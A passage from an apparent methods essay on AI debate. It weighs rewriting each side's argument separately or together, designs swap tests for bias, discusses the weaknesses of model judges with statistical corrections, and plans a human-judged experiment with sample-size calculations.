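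Some instructions make the two rewrites compete again. If the prompt sets one limit for both rewrites together, a longer first rewrite leaves fewer words for the second. A request for equal lengths has a similar effect, because the first rewrite sets the length of the second, as in the Mill Street example.

Separate allowances do not guarantee equal treatment either. Xu and colleagues asked for a set number of sentences per video, and in groups of four, the middle videos often had lower coverage than the first and last. On the longer household videos, this gap grew from 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points when the allowance rose from two sentences to six, because most of the added detail was about the first and last videos. Telling the models to give each video equal attention did not reliably help. A debate between two sides has no middle position, but the result suggests that a generous word limit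 would not by itself make the rewrites equally detailed.

The framing of a rewrite does not depend on how much space it has. Ma found an effect on similarity of meaning but none on factual consistency, and a similar effect could occur in two full-length rewrites. A rewrite of the case against closure could keep the points about the bus, the surgery and the nursery but call the plan "pedestrianising Mill Street" throughout, which is the name its supporters chose.

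## Rewriting each argument separately or both together

Rewriting each argument separately stops one side's vocabulary from spreading to the other, because the model never sees the two together. If it reads only the case against closure, it cannot borrow "pedestrianising" from the supporters. But separate calls can produce texts that don't match in length or tone, and a rebuttal may no longer address the argument it was written to answer.

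### The two procedures

Both designs can start from blinded arguments, with no sign of which side the requester supports.

| Step | Isolated | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The debate question and one argument, in a new conversation | The debate question and both arguments, labelled with random letters and in random order |
| Prompt | "Restate this argument in plain English. Keep every reason, figure and hedge, and add nothing." | The same instruction for each argument, plus "Do not move material between the arguments." |
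| Output | One rewrite per call, with the same model, prompt and settings for both sides | Two labelled rewrites in one reply, which a program separates |
| Checks | Compare each rewrite with its original for lost or added points and changes in length and certainty | The same, plus a search for points that have moved to the other side |

In either design, the question itself needs neutral wording. "Should the town pedestrianise Mill Street?" would introduce the supporters' term into every call.

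### What isolation removes

Rewriting each argument separately removes the effect of input order and also prevents the model from comparing the two sides as it writes. Xie and Alanwar show that other texts in the prompt can change a model's judgments. A small Qwen model marked a student's answer as correct when grading it alone, but as only partly correct in two of three batches with 24 other answers. Across five small models, 11–20% of decisions on student answers and harmful comments differed between grading each item alone and grading it in a random batch.

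Some of these differences were systematic. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches. Even the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. If rewriting works the same way, the opponent's text could change how a model treats an argument in every run, and shuffling the order would not correct this.

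The other biases occur even when a model is given only one argument. In experiments with no opposing argument, models changed the length and certainty of the text and edited human writing more heavily than machine writing. Rewriting each argument in a separate call would not prevent these changes.

Rewriting each argument in a separate call does not stop the model from favouring the side the requester prefers if the prompts reveal that preference. One prompt might ask the model to "make this case clear and convincing" and the other to "summarise these objections". Neither prompt looks unfair on its own, so this bias may be harder to spot than in a joint prompt.

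### What isolation costs

When a model rewrites each argument in a separate call, one call may return three brisk sentences and the other a formal paragraph. Each could be a good plain rewrite, but a judge would still see a difference in style. A model that rewrites both arguments together can match the two texts, although it may cut or pad one of them to do so. Word limits reduce the difference in length but not in tone.

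Separate calls also vary independently. Let s be the standard deviation of the change in an argument's persuasive strength when the same model rewrites it many times, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sides' changes. If s is the same for both sides,

standard deviation of the tilt = s × √(2(1 − ρ))

With isolated calls, ρ is zero. If s is 0.2, the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.28, and a tilt of that size raises one side's chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 57%. If a joint call tends to make both texts livelier or both duller, ρ might be 0.5, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. But if the two rewrites share a word limit, improving one may weaken the other. With ρ at −0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.35, so joint rewriting is not always steadier than isolated calls.

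Removing the randomness from a model's word choice only partly removes the variation in its output. When Yagubyan did this for two model judges, the share of verdicts that departed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A rewrite has many more words that can vary than a verdict does. Removing the randomness also increased certainty distortion in the paraphrasing experiments by Belem and colleagues.

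Rebuttals are a more serious problem, because they often refer to an argument without repeating it.

> **For closure, first round:** The next town closed its high street last year, and shop takings there rose by 12%.

> **Against closure, second round:** That proves nothing. They opened a 400-space car park the same month.

> **Rebuttal, rewritten alone:** This does not constitute proof. The council opened a 400-space car park in the same month.

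> **Rebuttal, rewritten with the first argument in view:** The 12% rise does not prove that the closure helped, because the next town opened a 400-space car park the same month.

In the isolated version, the model had to guess who "they" were. A judge would probably take "the council" to mean the council responsible for Mill Street, so the car park would sound like a reason to close the street, since drivers would have somewhere else to park. Suppose the original rebuttal added 0.4 to the opponents' persuasive strength and made the debate even. If the isolated version adds nothing, the tilt is 0.4 towards closure, and closure wins 60% of the time.

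Such losses cancel out only if both sides depend equally on rebuttal. Here, the opponents' best point is a reply, so they lose more. Rewriting the two texts of each round together would not help, because this rebuttal answers a text from the previous round. A rebuttal can also quote words that the rewriter has removed. If an opponent objects to the claim that cars "HAVE to go" but the judge has read only that the town "should close" the street, the opponent seems to have misquoted the other side.

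### Evidence from scoring texts singly or in pairs

A similar choice arises with model judges, which can score each text separately or compare two texts directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that style swayed direct comparisons much more easily. For pairs of MT-Bench answers, a model rewrote the answer that a judge had rejected, making it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Four open models then reversed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately.

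A second test helps explain the difference. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, judges who scored them separately gave both the same score 85–93% of the time. Judges who compared them directly declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. In the other comparisons, they apparently chose a winner based on style.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that the better method depends on the texts. They used ordinary MT-Bench answers and misleading pairs, in which one answer looks good but does not follow the instructions. They also tested a hybrid method in which the judge analyses each answer alone before comparing them. The table shows how often the verdict matched people's choices.

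| Method | Misleading pairs, GPT-4o-mini | Misleading pairs, GPT-4o | Ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary pairs, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 78.1% | 87.8% | 61.7% | 52.3% |
| Direct comparison | 68.0% | 85.9% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Separate analysis, then comparison | 78.1% | 86.2% | 64.1% | 69.5% |

On misleading pairs, direct comparison was 10 points worse for the smaller model and 2 points worse for the larger one. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts from direct comparison, the judge's explanation accurately described the weakness of the answer it chose.

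Other work favours comparison because separate scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Among 7,000 pairs, 59.8% tied on separate scores and 3.9% tied in direct comparison. Choosing by separate scores gave 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while direct comparison gave 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised both of these last two figures.

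Separate scores also vary between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores per answer from 12 judge models and found them inconsistent and bunched near the top of the scale. *TrustJudge* (2025) also reports cases in which the text with the lower separate score won the direct comparison.

Part of the advantage of comparison may come from calibration. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Separate ratings and a ranking built from paired comparisons ordered the papers about equally well, with correlations to human scores of 0.42 and 0.41. But the separate ratings were so generous that they rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the acceptance threshold,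 while the ranking rejected 66.4%. In a larger test of 11,513 papers, the researchers set each method to reject the same share of papers as the human scores did, and the separate ratings then agreed with people slightly better than the ranking did. A shared standard can therefore make separate judgments more comparable, which is also the purpose of giving isolated rewrites a common format.

The study with material closest to debate is *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026). Twelve open models compared pairs of arguments from a set of 1,271 on 20 topics. The best model agreed moderately with human choices (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and at most 7.75% of any model's labels changed across three runs. This suggests that models can compare arguments directly with fairly repeatable results, but the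 study did not have them score each argument separately.

These results are consistent with each other if comparison makes judges more sensitive to differences of every kind. It helps them detect small differences in quality, but it also lets them choose by style when the arguments differ in nothing else. A model that rewrites both arguments together might likewise notice that one is more assertive and give it firmer wording. But a rewriter does not have to choose between the arguments, and rewriting does not use the coarse scales that make separate scores unreliable. Seeing both arguments might even help a rewriter treat them alike. The judging studies are therefore a reason to test both designs, but they do not show which one biases debates less.

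### Intermediate designs

A rewriter that sees only one argument can fill in a fixed template, with fields such as conclusion, reasons, evidence and stated doubts. This reduces differences in layout and tone without putting both arguments into one prompt. However, the template favours arguments that divide easily into parts. A single long chain of reasoning may fit badly, and an argument from principle would leave the evidence field empty, which could look like a weakness.

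Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested a similar idea on model judges. Both answers in each pair reached the same correct conclusion, but one omitted a supporting step and displayed citations. When told to judge correctness and support but ignore how the citations looked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. In another design, one call rewrote both answers into fixed fields without the citations, and a second call compared the results. With this design, the three commercial models tested chose the more complete answer 97–100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single call.

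Part of this success may have come from the rewriting step. One of the fields recorded missing or weakened support, so the first call was already assessing the answers. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating that call as a neutral formatter. In a debate, such a field would insert the rewriter's criticism into a debater's argument, so the template should include only fields for what the debater wrote.

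Another design rewrites the two arguments together twice, once in each order. Picking one of the two runs at random has the same effect as shuffling the order. A consistency check compares the runs and accepts them only if each side's argument has the same points and certainty in both. This catches large order effects, but it may reject messy or unusual arguments more often. Repeating the process until two runs agree may produce blander versions of those arguments.

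Running both orders does not remove the effect of having the opponent's text in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar graded the same items in two different batches, and taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch left 52–60% of the disagreements between the batches. A program could also keep only the first rewrite from each order, so that each side's argument comes first in the input and output of its own run. The model could then not copy from one kept rewrite while writing the other, but each rewrite could still be influenced by the opponent's original, and the two might not match in length or tone.

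When a model rewrites a rebuttal separately, the prompt can include a neutral summary of the points being answered to keep the rebuttal intelligible. But the summary can introduce its own bias. If a debater claims that takings rose 12% and the summary leaves out the figure, the rewritten rebuttal may answer a weaker claim than the one the judge reads. A simpler method is to have debaters number their claims and identify the claim they are answering.

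The debates at Brown University show that a reply can still fit when the other side's wording changes. Liu and colleagues planned what each turn should argue separately from its style, so the opponent's unchanged rebuttal still fitted a restyled accusation. The exception was the verbosity condition, which added a reason that the rebuttal had not been written to answer. A debate rewriter that invents a reason would likewise leave the opponent with a reply that doesn't address it.

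Using a different model to rewrite each side's argument can prevent a debater's argument from being rewritten by a model of the same family. But any difference between the two rewriters then becomes a difference between the sides. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to raise certainty when rewriting news sentences and GPT-5.4 tended to lower it, so the side assigned to Gemini might sound more confident. Assigning the models at random balances this over many debates but not within one. It would be fairer to have each model rewrite both arguments, then choose at random which model's pair the judge reads.

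Finally, each author can approve the rewrite of their own argument before the judge sees it. The baker would notice that the rewrite had dropped the regulars in the queue, and the opponents of closure would notice that theirs had put the car park in the wrong town. But authors have little reason to reject changes that help them, such as dropping a caveat or inventing a reason. Approval also favours debaters with more time or skill, including a model that can check every word of a rewrite that a person may skim.

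Letting the opponent compare the rewrite with the original would help catch unfair gains. To limit disputes over style, debaters could be allowed to object only to specific changes in meaning. A third person who does not know which side objected could settle each objection. Both debaters would need the same deadline and the same limit on objections, or the more persistent one could still gain an advantage.

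## Testing a rewriting step for bias

A debater who checks a rewrite can see that a fact is missing, but not whether the model would have dropped the same fact from the other side's argument. A swap test can show this by changing one irrelevant fact and running the rewriter again. If the new rewrites help one side more than the old ones did, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the irrelevant fact has influenced the rewrites.

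### Four swaps and their estimators

Let m(x) be a score for a text x, such as its length, how certain it sounds or its persuasive strength. After rewriting, side A's lead over side B is

d = m(a′) − m(b′)

Each swap compares this lead between two versions of the same debate. The estimate is the average difference over many debates.

| Swap | Procedure | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input order | Put both arguments in one prompt, once with A first and once with B first | d(A first) − d(B first) |
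| Requester's side | Exchange "my argument" and "their argument", using both input orders each time | d(A is "mine") − d(B is "mine") |
| Side label | Exchange the names attached to the two texts, such as "Claude" and "a resident" | d(A has the label) − d(B has the label) |
| Author | Give A in a person's wording and B in a model's, then the reverse | d(A in human wording) − d(B in human wording) |

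The requester swap needs both input orders, as in Christian and Mazor's disputes, because the argument called "mine" might otherwise always come first. When the model rewrites each argument in isolation, there is no input order to test, but the other three swaps still apply.

In the first three swaps, the original arguments are the same in both runs, so if m is persuasive strength, the estimate is the difference in tilt between the runs. In the author swap, the originals differ and some tilt is desirable, so the estimator compares only the finished texts. The estimate is zero if the original wording no longer gives either side an advantage.

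### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester checks whether a rewriter makes the requester's side sound more certain. Readers rate the certainty of each rewrite from 0 to 100. The difference d is A's rating minus B's, averaged over the two input orders.

| Debate | d when A is "mine" | d when B is "mine" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | +9 | −3 | +12 |
| School uniforms | +4 | +2 | +2 |
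| Library hours | −6 | −10 | +4 |
| Bus fares | +12 | +3 | +9 |
| Dog park | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Street lights | +7 | −1 | +8 |

The average difference is +5 points, which suggests that the rewriter favours the requester. But with only six debates and a standard deviation of 6.1, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4, so the rewriter could still be fair. With 60 debates and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be 3.4 to 6.6.

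The tester should also run the same prompt twice, because a model's output varies even when the prompt doesn't. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, a 2026 paper on models that compare edited images, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images swapped places and 10.5% when the researchers repeated the query unchanged. The first figure alone would overstate the effect of order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models deciding legal disputes changed 11% to 58% of their verdicts when the order of the parties and their arguments was reversed. It checked for random variation using prompts without arguments, which is a less exact comparison than repeating the full prompt.

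Repeat runs also show whether the effect differs between debates. If the difference between two identical runs in the example has a standard deviation of 4, random variation accounts for 16 of the variance of 37, and the remaining 21 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.6. The requester would then gain almost nothing in some debates and about 10 points in others.

Such differences can cancel out in an average. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to score the writing in four documents under six filenames, 152 times for each combination. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored a document "from Chen" 0.05 points lower out of 10 than the same document "from Sergey". But it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. A second study with 90 model-written texts also found label effects that depended on the text.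 A rewriter could likewise favour the requester in debates about traffic and the opponent in debates about schools, yet appear fair on average.

The effect of a label can also depend on how the model receives the text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.69 points higher with the label "from Claude" when the text was in the prompt, but 0.28 points lower when the model opened the text as a file. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so a swap test should use the same software, prompt and settings as the real debates.

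### Making two versions of one argument

The author swap needs the same argument in two wordings, and producing the second is itself a rewriting task. A model that rewrites a person's argument in its own prose may also correct the spelling, drop a hedge or lose a fact, and any of these changes could cause a difference in the results.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how often rewriting changes a complaint in a way that could affect its outcome. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote complaints about financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found such a change in 3.3% of the sampled rewrites, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. They agreed only slightly on which rewrites contained one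 (Cohen's kappa was 0.16), so the true error rate is uncertain.

*VoirDire* (2026) separates the difference between a text's score and its rewrite's score into the intended change, accidental changes to the content, other unintended changes, and random variation in the judge. Repeating the judgement averages out only the random variation, so more data does not remove the effects of the unintended changes.

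Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a partial solution, which is to rewrite each text twice. They wanted to measure how a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a text, such as positive sentiment. Let r(y) be the reward for a text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For a text that has the attribute, the obvious comparison is

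r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))

If the rewriter also corrects spelling, this difference mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling. RATE instead restores the attribute with a second rewrite and compares the two rewrites:

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

For a text that starts without the attribute, the comparison is r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The estimate is the average of these differences over all texts. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and the effect of the correction tends to cancel.

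The main experiment tested whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos as it rewrote them. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after a rewrite that made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel seem to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

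Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. When the researchers applied RATE to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than with the plain comparison. Part of the apparent preference for long text came from other differences between long and short answers.

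The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes the attribute. For example, it must be as likely to correct typos in one direction as in the other. The method also assumes that the effect of these changes on the score adds to the effect of the attribute, without any interaction between the two. This second assumption would fail if a typo lowered the score more in a positive review than in a negative one.

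In an author swap, a tester could have one model rewrite a person's argument as model prose, then rewrite the result in a person's style. The tester would give both versions to the rewriter under test and compare its outputs. The model that does the conversions should be different from the rewriter, which might otherwise be editing its own text.

The assumptions are less safe here than with typos. If converting the text to model prose removes the baker's regulars from the queue, converting it back cannot restore them, so both versions lack them. The comparison is still fair, but it no longer tests what the rewriter does to such details. If the second conversion invents a new anecdote, the errors depend on the direction of conversion and do not cancel. A tester could avoid conversion by having a person and a model write from the same list of points, then checking both texts against the list,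 though each writer will still develop the points differently.

One can also test whether a model treats its own text differently. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave models drafts that broke an instruction, each with an edit that a program had confirmed as a correct fix. The model that wrote the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time, and a model from another family rejected it 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant over 85 drafts.

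The choice of comparison model strongly affected this result. Models' rejection rates for their own drafts ranged only from 14% to 18% across four model families, while the comparison models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. A family could therefore seem lenient towards its own drafts because its comparison models rejected drafts often. An author swap avoids this problem by keeping the rewriter fixed and changing only the text.

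### Measuring the text and measuring the verdict

A swap test can measure what happened to the text or what happened to the verdict.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words in each rewrite | Whether the extra words add anything |
| Certainty | Which version of a claim sounds surer | Whether the evidence justifies it |
| Premises kept | Share of each side's reasons that survive | Reasons that survive in a weaker form |
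| Edit distance | Number of characters changed | Whether the change helped or hurt |
| Verdict | Share of judges who choose each side | Which change in the text moved them |

Text measures are cheap enough to apply to thousands of rewrites, and they help a developer find the cause of a problem. If the rewriter keeps 95% of the requester's reasons and 80% of the opponent's, the developer should fix the prompt or the model before paying for human judges. To count reasons fairly, someone should list each side's reasons before the rewriting, and readers who do not know which side made the request should then check which ones remain. Readers can also compare how certain the texts sound, although they disagree a good deal. Belem and colleagues admitted annotators only if they gave the majority answer on at least four of five practice pairs, which makes ratings more consistent but may exclude people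 with unusual reactions.

The text measures don't show how much a change matters to a judge. A rewrite could add 20 words to one side without changing a vote, or keep the length the same but make that side lose the debate by replacing "140 delivery vans" with "some traffic". Only verdicts reflect the combined effect of all the changes, but a test based on them needs many more observations because each verdict is a single choice that also depends on the judge.

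### Why a model judge is a risky instrument

Model judges could supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but they may favour the same kinds of writing as the rewriter. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. For products, the models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. People chose GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time.

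Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own descriptions (an estimated 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6). Checking one company's rewriter with another company's judge may therefore not help, because both may prefer the same kind of prose.

Adding judges does not remove a bias they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. If a rewriter misreads an argument, a related judge might misread the original in the same way and approve the rewrite.

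A tester can correct a model judge's results if people have judged some of the same debates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the judge's errors from such a sample. Let q_A be the share of the debates people give to side A that the model also gives to A, and let q_B be the same for side B. If the model gives A a share p of all debates, the corrected estimate of the human share is

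θ = (p + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's errors differ between the things compared. An invented example shows how. People choose side A in 55% of debates when A is "mine" and in 50% when B is "mine". The model judge's accuracy differs between the two versions:

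| Version | Human share for A | q_A | q_B | Model share for A | Corrected with the second row's q values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is "mine" | 55% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 47.5% | 35% |
| B is "mine" | 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 55% | 50% |

The true effect is a gain of 5 points for the requester's side. The raw model verdicts show a loss of 7.5 points, and the correction doubles this to 15 because it divides by q_A + q_B − 1, which is 0.5. Correcting each version with its own q values would recover the true 55% and 50%. Fiedler found such a reversal in practice with biology questions. Both judge models were much better at grading one model's answers than another's, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

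Validation therefore needs human verdicts on rewritten debates from every version of the swap, not just evidence that the judge generally agrees with people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge matched the majority of human readers on 72% of pairs of arguments, while two readers agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This is a good result for the judge, but it doesn't show that its errors are the same for both sides of a swap. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, which subtracts people's preference for a kind of text from the judge's preference so that only the judge's excess counts as bias.

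Checking each version separately is expensive. With 300 human verdicts per version and 72% agreement, the agreement rate is still uncertain by about 5 points either way, which is as large as the effect in the example. Model verdicts can play a smaller part in a method called PPI++, which held up better in Fiedler's simulations:

estimate = human share + λ × (model share on the other debates − model share on the debates people judged)

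If people pick A as the winner in 52% of 300 debates, and the model picks A in 58% of those and 55% of 3,000 others, the sample of 300 probably slightly favoured A. With λ = 0.4, the estimate falls to 50.8%. The estimate is based on the human verdicts, and the model's verdicts are used only to correct for an unusual sample. This method still requires human verdicts for each version.

### An experiment with human judges

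The decisive experiment would give people either the original debate or a rewritten one and compare their verdicts. The debates need known answers that the judges are unlikely to know already. Carro and colleagues have suitable material, with 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical topics. The experiment could run as follows:

1. For each debate, prepare both sides' arguments in human and in model wording, and have people check that the two versions make the same points.
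2. Assign each judge at random to an original or a rewritten debate, and let each person judge only one.
3. For the rewritten debates, randomise the input order, the requester's side, the label and the author's wording independently. Use several rewrites of each debate, and keep every valid one, so that nobody can select the persuasive ones.
4. Randomise which side the judge reads first and which side has the correct answer.
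5. Record the verdict before asking about confidence or signs of bias.

The original debates should also vary in wording, to show whether standardisation removes an advantage that the wording gave one side.

A few debates should contain a deliberate change of substance, such as a rewrite that omits the decisive evidence. If the verdicts don't change, the judges may be reading too carelessly for a null result to mean much. Priest used such controls in the study of complaints, and the three systems that decided them reacted at least 49 times as strongly to changed facts as to changed style.

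Three outcomes matter. Accuracy is the share of verdicts for the correct side. Consistency is the chance that two people who read the same debate agree. If k out of n judges choose side A, an unbiased estimate of it is

consistency = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

With ten judges and seven votes for A, this gives (42 + 6) / 90 = 53%. The third outcome is the shift towards the favoured side, which is half the difference between A's share of the vote when the swapped fact favours A and A's share when it favours B. Liu and colleagues measured the shift in the same way for their restyled debates.

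The experiment needs all three measures because each can miss a problem that another detects. If a rewriter helps the requester in every debate, and the requester is right in half of them, it causes as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, and accuracy may not change. People may also agree with each other as often as before.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose that rewriting raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

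n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The two arms together therefore need about 3,120 judgements. A swap needs only about 780, or 390 per version, because the difference to detect is larger. If the favoured side gains 5 points whichever side it is, A wins 55% of the time when the fact favours A and 45% when it favours B, a difference of 10 points.

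These figures assume that the judgements are independent. People who read the same debate tend to give similar verdicts because some debates are easier than others, so each extra judge of one debate adds less information. With m judges per debate and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and each arm uses different debates:

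| Judges per debate | Growth factor | Judgements per arm | Debates per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2,180 | 440 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4,520 | 230 |

Using every debate in both arms reduces the amount of data needed, because a debate's difficulty then affects both results equally. The effect of rewriting can still vary between debates, so a few debates with hundreds of judges each would not be enough.

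Ignoring this kind of grouping can produce a false discovery. When Żatuchin analysed individual choices, models seemed to have a highly significant preference for their own text (z = 3.9). The preference was not significant in a test that compared whole pairings of writer and judge (p = 0.14), because the pairings differed about four times as much as chance would explain.

The Brown University study paid each judge $4.50. At that rate, 3,120 judgements would cost about $14,000 before bonuses and fees. Using 20 judges per debate and separate debates in each arm would raise the total to about $41,000.

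### The nearest published experiment

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though some related studies have measured how people judge text that a model has rewritten. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. They tended to find the new versions clearer and more exciting, but disagreed about which versions seemed more trustworthy. However, the texts were not opposing arguments, and the participants did not decide which side was right.

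Priest's study of complaints is closest in design, because it compares decisions on original and standardised texts. In that study, language models chose between no action, a non-financial remedy and a payment. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints in the style of college-educated or wealthier writers. Priest then had it rewrite 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles, into plain, neutral and polite English before making its decisions. The gap for education fell by 94% and the gap for social class by 87%. The model remained about as sensitive to changes in the facts as before.

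The same standardised texts had a different effect on Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy. Jev slightly favoured older and college-educated styles before standardisation, and younger and less educated ones by nearly as much afterwards. Both models were given the same rewrites, so a check on the texts alone could not have predicted this difference, and human judges could differ from both models.

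Standardisation also did not make decisions clearly more consistent. The average difference between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of one complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 2, a drop that chance could explain. Rewriting a complaint into one style removes some differences in wording but introduces new ones, because the rewriter words each version slightly differently. The complaints had no known correct outcome, so Priest could not test whether standardisation made the decisions more accurate.
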